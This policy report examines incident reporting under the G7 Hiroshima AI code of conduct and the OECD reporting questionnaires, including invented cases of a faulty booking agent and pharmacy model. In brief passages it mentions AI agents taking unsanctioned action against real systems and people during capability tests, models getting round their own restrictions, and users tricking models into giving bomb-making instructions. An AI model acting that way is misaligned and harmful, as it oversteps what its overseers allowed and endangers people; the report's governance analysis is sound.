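# Incident sharing under the G7 Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI developers

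## The Hiroshima AI Process and who takes part in it

The Hiroshima AI Process is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) that the leaders of the Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, began in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. Its main product is a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, which the leaders issued on 30 October 2023. The code has 11 actions. In the fourth, the G7 asks developers to work towards sharing information and reporting incidents, among themselves and with governments, civil society and academia. Since February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has run a questionnaire, called the reporting framework, in which organisations describe how they apply the code. The OECD publishes their answers.

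None of this has given governments a shared store of incident reports. The reasons are harder to understand partly because "reporting" in the Hiroshima AI Process usually means an organisation describing its own practices, and only sometimes means telling others that something has gone wrong.

### The G7 and the OECD

The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part, including in the Paris meeting described in *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). The group has no founding treaty or permanent secretariat. The presidency rotates among the members each year, and the country that holds it hosts the meetings and steers the agenda. Four countries have held the presidency since the Hiroshima AI Process began: Japan in 2023,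 Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025 and France in 2026.

The OECD, by contrast, has a headquarters in Paris and a standing staff. In a press release on the reporting framework, the OECD (2026) described itself as a global policy forum that works with over 100 countries. Much of its work is collecting comparable information and drafting non-binding standards that governments adopt. These include the OECD AI Principles of 2019, which the G7 extended when it wrote the code.

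The G7 probably gave the follow-up work to the OECD for practical reasons. A questionnaire that organisations answer every year needs a website, a contact point and people to process the answers, which a twelve-month presidency can't easily supply. The OECD was also involved from the start. The leaders' communiqué of 20 May 2023 instructed ministers to set up the process in cooperation with the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which was then a separate intergovernmental initiative and has since merged with the OECD's AI work. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications excerpts the communiqué in *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (2026), a guide for organisations that want to take part. In the code, the G7 also promised to develop monitoring tools in consultation with the OECD, GPAI and others. The code's text is on the ministry's *Documents of Achievement* page.

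The G7 governments own the code and decide what they want from it, while the OECD runs the questionnaire at their request. Neither role includes receiving reports of particular incidents.

### From the summit to the second round of filings

At Hiroshima, the G7 leaders asked for a discussion of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, before the end of 2023. They suggested that it cover governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use. The code added incidents five months later. It was part of a package that the G7 completed in December 2023. According to *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, the other parts were an OECD report on generative AI, two sets of guiding principles and a programme of joint projects.

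The G7 now had a code of conduct but no way of seeing whether developers followed it. Ministers took this up in Trento on 15 March 2024, under Italy's presidency. In an annex to the Trento Declaration, they undertook to find tools for monitoring how the code is applied by organisations "that will commit to these outcomes on a voluntary basis". The passage is quoted in *Hiroshima AI Process* by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit that follows and supports the process. The G7's working group on digital and technology policy then called on the OECD to design the tools.

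The OECD drafted a questionnaire with the G7 governments and outside experts, and piloted it from 9 July to 6 September 2024. *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024), a summary published by the Italian presidency, reports that 20 organisations in 10 countries took part. They included developers of advanced systems, start-ups, research institutions and AI auditing firms. Five of the countries were G7 members (Canada, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US); no organisations from France or Italy took part. The G7 members saw the results on 18 September and agreed on the questionnaire by the end of the year.

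The OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025. Thirteen companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had committed to it in advance, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*. The first filings (organisations' published answers) appeared on 22 April 2025. CAIDP names 17 organisations in this first batch, while *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) gives 19, citing Japan's communications ministry. Both counts include seven Japanese companies.

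After that the number rose slowly, to 20 by June 2025 and 25 by the end of the year. The list in the guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications contains nine Japanese organisations, seven American and nine from elsewhere. They range from Google and OpenAI to Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. The ministry marks no entry as British, French or Italian, but it gives one organisation's location only as "Europe".

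The OECD replaced the questionnaire with version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, at a side event in Paris the day before a meeting of G7 digital ministers. The OECD (2026) said it wanted a simpler form that small and medium-sized firms could manage and that suited organisations deploying AI as well as those building models. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it (the Japanese ministry counted 57), many of them French, such as Mistral AI, Criteo and the Paris transport operator RATP.

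The OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, written by three staff members and published in November 2026, is based on 31 filings that organisations submitted between June and September. The OECD published most of this second round on 2 October. The 31 organisations answered a new questionnaire, and adding them to the earlier 25 does not give the total number that have ever filed. Seven of the 31 are Japanese, as 春夏冬 notes, the same number as in April 2025 and two fewer than had filed by May 2026. The OECD will use filings it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analytical report.

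On 20 October 2026, the French chair of an online meeting of G7 digital ministers said that members needed a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents involving frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. The chair named the reporting framework as one of several existing efforts governments could draw on.

### What taking part means

The G7 describes the code as voluntary guidance that organisations in business, academia, civil society and the public sector "may endorse". The text sets out no procedure for endorsing it and no register of those who have. The code is not a treaty and there is nothing to sign, so the term "signatories" is imprecise. People who use it usually mean companies that have filed a report, and "reporting organisations" is more exact. A developer can also follow all 11 of the code's actions without filing.

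The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires an organisation that files to come from an eligible jurisdiction, answer every question, attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge, and file again at least every 12 months. The OECD secretariat checks that the jurisdiction is eligible, every question is answered and the links work, but it does not check whether the answers are true. It then publishes the filing in full and lists the organisation's name and logo under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process).

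After the 2024 pilot, the G7 wanted a brand to identify organisations that take part. The brand has a limited meaning, because the OECD does not treat a listing as an endorsement of an organisation's practices or a certificate that it complies with the code. The OECD may remove an organisation that misses the annual deadline, ignores a request for further information, turns out to be in an ineligible jurisdiction, or has acted inconsistently with its own filing. The last ground is potentially the most serious, since a company might describe an incident procedure and then fail to use it. But the secretariat does not examine the substance of filings, so it is unlikely to discover this by itself. Someone else would have to reveal it, and even then the company would lose only its place on a web page.

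### The Friends Group and the Partners' Community

Two other bodies carry the Hiroshima name, and neither consists of reporting organisations.

The Friends Group is for governments that support what Japan calls the spirit of the process. Japan's then prime minister, Kishida Fumio, announced it at an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024, with more than 49 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. Its members include many countries outside the G7, such as Laos, Nigeria and Viet Nam. Joining is voluntary and does not require members to report anything.

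The Partners' Community is for companies, international organisations and other bodies that want to support the Friends Group's work. It began in February 2025 with 16 members. Its members include Adobe, CAIDP, Google, OpenAI and the World Bank. Membership is separate from filing. Adobe, for example, was a member in 2025 but is not among the 25 organisations that had filed by May 2026.

Both bodies have grown faster than the list of reporting organisations. In October 2025 the Friends Group had 57 countries and one region, and the Partners' Community had 26 organisations, according to *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025) from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. By the Friends Group's second in-person meeting, in Tokyo in March 2026, they had 66 countries and regions and 38 organisations, according to the ministry's *Outcome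 of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026). The latest ministry lists that 春夏冬 cites show 69 countries plus the European Union in August 2026, and 52 partner organisations in October.

The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group is a network of 70 governments and regional bodies, which have so far used it for purposes other than exchanging incident reports. The action plan that the group adopted in Tokyo contains no item on incident reports (Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group, 2026). In the plan, governments and partners offered workshops on the reporting framework, seminars, studies of how different national rules fit together, and training courses. Under the heading "information sharing", members propose to hold seminars and to post material about AI governance on their websites.

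### Incidents, hazards and the ways of passing them on

The code does not define an incident, so this report borrows the OECD's definition from its separate work. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an AI incident but has not done so. For example, it would be a hazard if a test found that a model could help someone shut down a power station, and an incident if someone used the model to do it.

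The code's fourth action puts two further terms side by side, information sharing and incident reporting, which people often confuse. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, distinguished them in its slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge, such as a new way of getting round a model's safeguards. It runs in several directions between companies, researchers and governments, and doesn't require a particular event to prompt it. Incident reporting is a formal notice that a particular event has happened. It normally goes one way, from a company to an authority, within a set time.

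The Frontier Model Forum's definition of incident reporting covers only notices to a government body, whereas the code also asks developers to report incidents to one another, civil society and academia. Defining incident reporting as notifying any designated recipient of a particular event fits the code better. The distinction between sharing and reporting has practical consequences for companies. In the same slides, the Forum warned against sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, presumably because companies would then share less.

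The code does not provide for an incident pool, which is a store of incident reports that several governments contribute to and can all consult.

A hypothetical case shows how a company's filing, an incident report, an exchange between governments and an incident pool differ. Suppose a Canadian company sells hospitals an AI agent that books appointments. Its filing, which the OECD publishes on its website, says that the company logs incidents and keeps a team on call. Months later, the agent deletes 400 bookings one night in Toronto, and several patients miss treatment they needed. Nobody would learn about this from the filing. When the company tells the Canadian health authorities what happened, it is reporting an incident. If Canadian officials then warn their counterparts in Japan, where hospitals use the same agent, the two governments have exchanged incident information. An official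 in Italy would still know nothing about the incident, but with an incident pool could look it up without first having to know to ask Canada.

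## What the code says about incidents

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is eight pages long and uses the word "incident" four times. Three are in Action 2, which covers what developers do after they release a system. The fourth is in the heading of Action 4, on information sharing and the reporting of incidents. The five paragraphs beneath that heading mention several kinds of information a developer might share, but not incidents.

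### Action 4

In the heading, the G7 asks developers to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among themselves and with industry, governments, civil society and academia.

The code asks developers to "work towards" information sharing, but doesn't require them to achieve it. A company that has joined an industry forum and is still negotiating what the members will tell each other is working towards information sharing, even if it has never reported an incident to anyone. It is also unclear which companies the code covers. It is for developers of "the most advanced AI systems", including generative AI and foundation models (large models that other companies can build products on), but it gives no measure of how large or capable these systems must be. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, a paper by two legal scholars, suggests that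 the G7 kept the description loose so that it could adapt to changes in the technology.

The first paragraph under the heading lists what to share: evaluation reports, information on security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities (intended or not), and attempts "by AI actors" to get round safeguards. The list is open-ended, so a developer can add incidents to it. But most of the items named can exist before anyone has been harmed, and would often count as hazards in the OECD's terms. Only the last item refers to events, and those attempts may fail and harm nobody.

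The phrase "AI actors" narrows that last item further. In a September 2023 statement, G7 ministers used the term to mean developers, deployers and users, all of whom are people or organisations (G7, 2023). The item therefore covers a user tricking a model into giving bomb-making instructions, but not a model getting round its own restrictions while carrying out a task. A developer could still share the second kind of episode as a dangerous unintended capability.

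In the second paragraph, the G7 asks organisations to set up or join "mechanisms" for developing shared standards, tools and best practices. The third paragraph covers documentation and transparency, particularly for systems that cause significant risks.

The fourth paragraph says developers should work with other organisations to "share and report relevant information to the public" and should "collaborate and share the aforementioned information with relevant public authorities, as appropriate". It uses "report" only for the public, so only the heading asks developers to report incidents to governments, though this may just be loose drafting. The G7 does not explain which authorities are relevant. They could be in the developer's country or the country where the harm occurred, and they could be AI specialists or the regulator of the industry concerned.

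Action 4 ends with the sentence "Such reporting should safeguard intellectual property rights." Intellectual property is the only interest it explicitly protects. It has no similar sentence about the privacy of people harmed by an incident or about keeping technical details from attackers, though a developer could interpret the word "responsible" to cover both. A company could also use the intellectual property sentence to justify withholding details of a model's training that outsiders would need to understand why the model failed.

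Action 4 uses the word "appropriate" four times, and there is a good argument for allowing companies some discretion. A test report that explains how a model could help someone make a pathogen shouldn't be made public. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) quotes a similar warning from the Frontier Model Forum that greater transparency can create "information hazards" in high-risk domains. But "as appropriate" equally covers a company that withholds a failure because it is embarrassing.

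### Action 2

In Action 2, the G7 says that organisations should monitor their systems after deployment for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and "take appropriate action" on what they find. It encourages them to consider helping outsiders find and report flaws, for example by paying bounties or running contests. It also encourages them to keep "appropriate documentation of reported incidents" and to work with others to fix the problems. Where appropriate, channels for reporting vulnerabilities should be open to a diverse set of people.

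Under Action 2, users and customers report problems to the developer, which records them and repairs the system. The G7 doesn't ask the developer to send these records anywhere, and no sentence connects them with the sharing in Action 4, so a developer could keep an excellent incident log and never show it to anyone outside the company.

Action 2 also applies only from deployment. Failures in testing before release come under Action 1, on identifying and reducing risks, which asks developers to document their testing but doesn't mention incidents. This gap matters more now than in 2023. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes accounts that the UK AI Security Institute and two developers published in July 2026, of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests.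 Action 4 is wider than Action 2, since it applies "across the AI lifecycle", but Pistillo and Stix point out that it doesn't require developers to share anything before they deploy a model.

### What governments promise in the preamble

Most of the code is addressed to organisations. The preamble covers the governments' own role, and they promise little. They "commit to develop proposals" for monitoring tools, which later became the OECD questionnaire, to help organisations "stay accountable" for carrying out the 11 actions. Governments therefore undertook to monitor whether organisations follow the code, and they could keep this promise in full without ever receiving an incident report.

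The preamble also allows jurisdictions to take "their own unique approaches" to implementing the actions, and the G7 asks organisations to follow the code while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules. This flexibility made agreement easier among governments with very different plans for regulation. It also means that two G7 members can both act consistently with the text even if they implement Action 4 in incompatible ways, or if one of them does nothing about it.

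The G7 described the code as a living document and undertook to review it as necessary, so it could have filled in the details later. But the work plan in the ministers' statement of 1 December 2023 has no item on incidents (G7, 2023). The ministers planned to win over more governments, encourage more developers to commit to the code, publish a website listing the organisations that commit, develop the monitoring tools and continue joint projects.

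Alongside the code, the ministers adopted guiding principles for everyone who develops, deploys or uses advanced AI. These repeat the code's 11 headings and add a twelfth, in which the G7 encourages all relevant AI actors to "cooperate and share information, as appropriate" about emerging risks and vulnerabilities. The twelfth principle extends the request to companies that only use other firms' models, but it does not mention incidents either.

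### Where the wording came from

Before the Hiroshima AI Process began, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) had already recommended that developers share incidents, using centralised databases as these matured. Lessons from this sharing could then inform any later government effort to require or encourage reporting.

The closest forerunner of Action 4 is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), published that July, which sets out eight voluntary commitments by several AI companies. In the second, the companies promise to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, and attempts to circumvent safeguards. They also promise to set up or join a forum where they can "develop, advance, and adopt" shared standards and best practices. Action 4 repeats nearly all of this, much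 of it word for word. The fourth commitment, about rewarding outsiders who find flaws, mentions "bounty systems, contests, or prizes", a phrase that also appears in Action 2.

These matches are too close to be a coincidence, and the White House had announced in the same document that it would work with allies on an international code of conduct. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's digital chief, said on 31 May 2023 that the EU and the US were drafting a voluntary code to put before G7 leaders, according to Inside Privacy's *EU and US lawmakers agree to draft AI code of conduct*. The topics she named included risk audits and transparency.

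The G7 made two important changes to the American text. It added incidents, a word that doesn't appear in the White House document, to the information to be shared. It also left out the sentence containing the only suggestion about how to share information. The American version says the forum or mechanism "can facilitate the sharing of information" on emerging risks and threats, as well as agreeing standards, while the mechanisms in Action 4 are only for standards, tools and best practices.

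The G7 added references to incidents in the autumn of 2023. On 7 September, G7 ministers published ten possible principles for developers, including one on "responsible information sharing" and another on vulnerabilities after deployment, but neither mentioned incidents. By 13 October, when the European Commission opened a survey on the G7's *International Draft Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI systems*, both principles mentioned them. The final version, the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System*, was published with the code and has a shorter version of Action 4, so comparing the two shows what the code alone added.

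| Text | Date (2023) | Reporting of incidents | What to share | Other provisions on sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitment 2 | July | No | Trust and safety risks, dangerous or emergent capabilities, attempts to circumvent safeguards | A forum for standards, which can also carry information on risks and threats |
| G7 ministers' list | 7 September | No | Not specified | None |
| G7 draft principle 4 | 13 October | In the heading | Security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities, attempts to circumvent safeguards | None |
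| G7 final principle 4 | 30 October | In the heading | The same, plus evaluation reports | None |
| G7 code, Action 4 | 30 October | In the heading | The same as the final principle | Mechanisms for standards, documentation, sharing with the public and public authorities, protection of intellectual property |

The words "reported incidents" in Action 2 may come from Canada. In September 2023, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) published a voluntary code that asks developers to "maintain a database of reported incidents after deployment". The government added this measure while drafting the code, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Uncovering gaps in Canada’s Voluntary Code of Conduct for generative AI*. The G7 drafters very probably knew the Canadian text, because Action 5 of the G7 code includes, almost unchanged, its line about training staff so that they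 "are familiar with their duties and the organization's risk management practices".

If Canada was the source, that would help explain why incident reports under Action 2 go no further than the developer. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada explains in its *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct* that a company operating an AI system should tell the developer about an incident that may need the developer's intervention. The developer keeps a database of these reports so that it can update the system, and governments have no role in it. However, the Canadian code doesn't explain the heading of Action 4, because it has no clause on reporting incidents to governments or academia.

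### What drafters and commentators said it was for

The drafters left little explanation of the new words. The European Commission's *Commission Welcomes G7 Leaders' Agreement on Guiding Principles* lists incident reporting among the measures the principles encourage, along with information sharing and investment in cybersecurity. The code gives developers very little guidance on incidents, although the same document says it will provide "detailed and practical guidance". In December, the ministers reprinted the heading of Action 4 without comment.

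Inflection AI was more specific, describing the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as extending to "adequate sharing mechanisms to report harms and vulnerabilities". It also welcomed the code as a way of making the White House commitments apply globally. Pistillo and Stix wrote a year later that none of the companies behind the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a separate set of promises, had explicitly endorsed the G7 code. But Inflection, which they count among those companies, had done so in October 2023.

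Others saw the sharing clauses mainly as a way to learn what models can do. When the White House commitments came out, Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, welcomed the emphasis on outside testing and on sharing best practices because, he said, nobody had a straightforward way to identify the full extent of AI systems' dangerous capabilities (CNAS, 2023). Pistillo and Stix likewise discuss the code as a way to give governments early warning of dangerous capabilities, and deliberately leave aside incidents after deployment. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* does mention incidents, but classifies Action 4 as "stakeholder engagement" and Action 2 as risk management.

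These readings of Action 4 are all reasonable, because its body text is mostly about capabilities and risks. They also suggest that few people in 2023 and 2024 treated it as the basis of an incident reporting system. In 2024, CSIS's *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* argued that developing the code further would need extensive advice from companies on what was relevant and technically feasible.

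### What the text leaves out

A working system for reporting incidents has to settle several practical matters, and the code leaves seven of them open.

The most basic question is how to define an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) explains that the definition affects what people monitor, report, classify and investigate. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes alleged harms and "near harm" events, whereas the OECD would class a near miss as a hazard. Two companies could apply these definitions to the same close call and disagree about whether it was an incident, and neither would be wrong under Action 4.

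The code also has no severity threshold. It calls for organisations to act in proportion to risk, but doesn't specify how many people must be hurt, or how much money lost, before a developer should tell someone. Without a threshold, a company is more likely to report too little than too much, because reporting takes time and may damage its reputation, though it could in theory report every wrong answer its chatbot gives.

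The code sets no deadline for sharing information about incidents, so a developer can share it the next morning or include it in a summary a year later. Pistillo and Stix found that the arrangements they compared in 2024, both voluntary and mandatory, were vague about what developers should disclose and when.

The code mentions four groups of recipients in the heading and adds the public and "relevant public authorities" in the body, but it gives no office or address for any of them. Pistillo and Stix proposed that developers send information about dangerous capabilities to their national AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institutes would exchange this information with one another if they could keep it secure.

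The code has no reporting form, so governments would find it hard to compare any reports they received. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* summarises one proposal for every report to cover the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected and the surrounding context. If one developer supplied all of this and another sent two sentences, an official could not easily tell whether they were describing the same fault.

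The code also has no rules on confidentiality, apart from the sentence on intellectual property. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) describes what such rules might look like. In one version, developers report only to government and can restrict the most dangerous details to particular parts of it. If other developers or outside experts also receive reports, the company's name can be removed first. The G7 instead lists competitors, officials, academics and campaigners together, without saying whether they should all receive the same information. A cautious company may therefore give all of them only what it would be willing to publish.

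Finally, governments have no duty to pass on what they learn. This gap matters most for an incident pool, because even if companies reported perfectly, each government would have only the reports sent to it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes such sharing in its criteria for assessing incident reporting, which cover an official reporting channel, formal obligations, coverage of near misses, and arrangements for referring information among institutions or notifying the public. The code doesn't establish an official channel, an obligation or a referral arrangement. It does better on near misses, since a developer could choose to share one as a safety risk.

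Some binding laws supply several of the missing elements within their own territory, but they also have gaps. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of California's law on frontier models with the EU AI Act, which found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to the international rules on air accidents, which do require near misses to be investigated, on a no-blame principle.

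### An invented case: harm in another G7 country

Suppose a British company develops a model, and an Italian pharmacy chain uses it to answer customers' questions. After an update, the model begins to confuse two units of measurement in its Italian replies. Over one weekend, six people take the wrong dose of a heart medicine and end up in hospital. In two other cases, a pharmacist notices the mistake in time. A hospital group in Japan also runs the updated model, but on its own servers, where the British company cannot reverse the update.

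On Monday the pharmacy chain wants to alert the developer. Under Action 2, the G7 encourages the developer to consider helping users report problems but does not require it, so there may or may not be an address to write to.

The developer finds the fault, withdraws the update from its own service and writes an entry in its incident log. The code covers this stage best. In Action 2, the G7 asks developers to monitor and take appropriate action, and encourages them to keep documentation and work with others on a fix. It doesn't say what the entry should contain. Six people in hospital would count as an incident under almost any definition, but the developer has to decide whether to record the two near misses.

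The developer must then decide whom to tell. Action 4 points to "relevant public authorities". These might include Italy's medicines regulator, because the patients are Italian, or the UK AI Security Institute, because the company is British. The developer could write to both, or conclude that the pharmacy chain should deal with the Italian authorities, since the chain chose to use the model for medical questions. The code supports any of these choices, but laws on medicines or product safety may already settle the matter.

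Suppose the developer writes to the British institute three weeks later. It says that an update caused errors with units in one language, but leaves out how it trained the update, citing intellectual property. It would be hard to show that the developer had departed from Action 4, because it has shared information on a safety risk with a public authority in a form it considered appropriate. This difficulty also limits the code's indirect legal force. *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* notes that courts may take voluntary codes into account when deciding liability, but the code sets no time limit, so a lawyer for the six patients would struggle to show that three weeks was too long.

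Under Action 4, the developer should also share information with other developers and the public. A short blog post about errors with units might be enough for both audiences. Another company that had trained a model on similar data could learn from the post if someone there happened to read it and it had enough detail.

The British officials now know about a fault that could affect patients in Japan. They may well call their counterparts in Tokyo, but the code includes neither a request to do so nor a rule on whether they may repeat what the company told them. If they don't call, the hospital group will have to rely on a warning from the developer, and the Japanese government may never hear about the fault.

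## The OECD questionnaires of 2025 and 2026

When the G7 asked the OECD for a way to monitor the code, the OECD chose a questionnaire. That choice largely determined what became of the incident sharing called for in Action 4, because a questionnaire is a good way to find out what companies usually do but a poor way to learn about individual incidents soon after they happen.

### How sharing incidents became describing practices

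The OECD's *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024), the draft it tested in the summer of 2024, gives the text of each action in the code with questions underneath. Under Action 4, where the G7 asks developers to work towards reporting incidents, the OECD asked how an organisation shares information about incidents with others. A company can answer that completely by describing whom it would contact, through which forum and under what agreement, without mentioning anything that has happened.

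The OECD still uses the words in this way. Its introduction to the scheme, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, says that organisations report on their "practices and policies" in several areas, including incident reporting. A reader could easily take that to mean companies report incidents to the OECD.

Asking about practices is a reasonable way to monitor a code of conduct, but the OECD could also have asked for evidence, such as how many incidents a company had reported in the past year and to whom. There are decent arguments against this. Without a shared definition of an incident, the numbers would not be comparable. A company that looked hard for problems would find more of them and appear worse than a careless competitor. Some companies would probably not have filed at all, since filing is voluntary and public.

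Companies also had a large part in designing the questionnaire. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names 17 organisations in the task force that advised on it. Most were organisations that might answer it themselves, such as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but the non-profit SaferAI and two research bodies also took part. The 2024 draft that came out of this process was in some ways more direct about incidents than either later version, which suggests that the companies did not simply keep awkward questions out.

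### The 2024 draft and the response to it

The draft had a separate section for Action 4, titled "Incident Management and Reporting". The OECD asked how organisations shared information about incidents and whether they used other organisations' incident reports to identify risks. In a separate yes-or-no question, it asked whether they reported incident-related information publicly. At the end of the section, it invited links to documents such as "policies to report incidents to public authorities where appropriate".

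In the section on Action 2, the OECD invited companies to link to "documentation on reported incidents and mitigation", which was one example in a list of optional documents. No later version came as close to a request for actual incidents.

Twenty organisations tried out the draft. The OECD's *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) summarises their feedback. They praised the draft's broad coverage and close match with the code. The most common request, made by 14 of the 20, was for the OECD to merge overlapping questions. Thirteen asked for more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and links, and 12 for clearer instructions, including word limits and examples. Nine wanted the OECD to explain ambiguous terms, including "significant incidents". Six asked for a better fit with other voluntary schemes.

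Another six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of these worried that confidential or commercially sensitive information might be published. The OECD also records a suggestion that organisations could choose between levels of disclosure, for instance by letting the OECD publish only aggregate results.

The G7 members had already kept the pilot answers secret, which the OECD said encouraged participants to be open about their difficulties. The same reasoning would have supported a confidential part in the final questionnaire, but the plan was to publish later answers and tell organisations to leave out anything sensitive. This dealt with the four companies' worry about leaks, but it also meant that the OECD would not receive sensitive information, which details of a recent failure often are.

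The OECD did more to reduce repetition. After the pilot, the Italian presidency planned to compare the draft with other reporting schemes and shorten it, according to *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process*. The draft had 53 numbered questions, arranged under the code's 11 actions. Version 1 has 39, in seven thematic sections. The reduction is partly cosmetic, because the OECD often put two or three of the old questions into one box.

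The reorganisation cut more from the incident questions than from most others. The OECD removed the separate section on Action 4 and moved its contents to three parts of the form. The yes-or-no question on public reporting became the last sentence of a longer question. The OECD also dropped the prompt about policies for reporting to public authorities, which was the only question in the draft that mentioned telling a government about an incident.

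The request to explain terms had little effect on the form. Version 1 does not define an incident or a significant incident, and the OECD asks each organisation for its own definition of "unreasonable risks". Organisations had to find help elsewhere, such as in the guide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, which explains what the questions are for and what an answer might contain.

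### Version 1: eight questions that mention incidents

Eight of the 39 questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* mention incidents. Four of them, all in the section on identifying risks, are mainly about how a company finds out that something is wrong.

In question 1b, the OECD asks what practices an organisation uses to identify and evaluate risks, including incidents and misuse. A complete answer might say that the company scans conversations for signs of misuse, that staff review complaints weekly, and that a particular team sorts them by severity. Readers could then judge whether the company would be likely to notice a fault, but they would not learn whether it had noticed any.

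Question 1d is the only one in version 1 with a yes-or-no box. It concerns whether the organisation uses incident reports, including those from other organisations, to help identify risks. The question is useful because sharing a report achieves nothing unless someone reads it. But an organisation could answer "yes" whether its staff check a public database every morning or a manager once raised a news article in a meeting, and the form has no follow-up question to distinguish the two.

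Question 1e covers the metrics a company uses to evaluate risk, whether a diverse set of people can use its channels for reporting vulnerabilities and incidents, and whether it rewards those who disclose problems. A complete answer would show whether ordinary users or only security researchers can report faults, in which languages, and how much the company pays for a useful report. But a company could write two pages about metrics and barely address the rest. Question 1f has a similar problem because it combines the use of outside experts with whether the company can receive reports from third parties. A thorough company would give an address for reports and describe what happens to them after they arrive.

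Two questions deal with the company's response. Question 2h is about how an organisation addresses incidents and misuse after release. A complete answer would summarise its response plan, covering how it ranks severity, who has the authority to switch off a feature, and how soon it tells affected customers. This could help a hospital choose between suppliers. Question 4d is about whether and how the organisation documents the steps it takes. The company could describe what its incident log contains, how long it keeps the entries and who reads them. It keeps the log itself internal, as it does under Action 2 of the code.

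Only questions 4e and 4f are about sharing information with others. In 4e, the OECD asks how an organisation shares relevant information about vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. In 4f, it asks whether and how the organisation shares information about incidents with "relevant other stakeholders", and whether it reports incident-related information publicly. The two questions overlap a good deal, despite the complaints about repetition.

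A complete answer to 4f would be the most useful part of any filing. The company would name the recipients, say how serious an incident must be before it contacts them, give a time limit and link to whatever it has published. It would then have settled for itself several matters that the code leaves open. But 4f also repeats the code's phrase "as appropriate", and neither 4e nor 4f mentions governments, so a company could answer both in detail without saying whether it would ever contact one.

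In the eight questions, the OECD does not ask for a count, list or account of actual incidents. A company that had no incidents in 2025 and one that had 300 could both accurately submit the same answers, word for word.

The phrasing of the questions also limited what organisations were likely to write. In *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out that many questions take the form "Does your organization do X?", which draws out little about what a company does in practice. They attribute this to the OECD designing the questionnaire to document and compare organisations' approaches, not to evaluate how well those approaches work.

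### Version 2.0: more boxes and more recipients

The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* reports that organisations that filed in the first round later asked for drop-down menus, structured answers and separate modules for different roles. Bogen and colleagues also recommended mixing structured and open questions, so that readers could see where organisations agreed. The OECD tested a new version of the questionnaire with organisations from seven countries and launched it in May 2026.

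The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* has 31 numbered questions. Most begin with tick boxes, often followed by a request for a description. Asterisks mark the required parts, and icons show which questions the OECD recommends for model developers, application developers (who build products on models) and deployers (who put those products to use).

Question 2 lists many ways to find risks before and after release, with one box for "Incident reports, including reports shared by other organizations". On its own, a tick there would be no more informative than a "yes" to the old 1d. Question 2B improves on this by requiring organisations to describe how they use such reports to spot new problems, update their risk assessments and trigger corrective action. A strong answer might include a real example, such as a company tightening its own agent's permissions after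 a rival's agent deleted a customer's files. However, the OECD does not ask for an example, and a general description of the procedure is enough.

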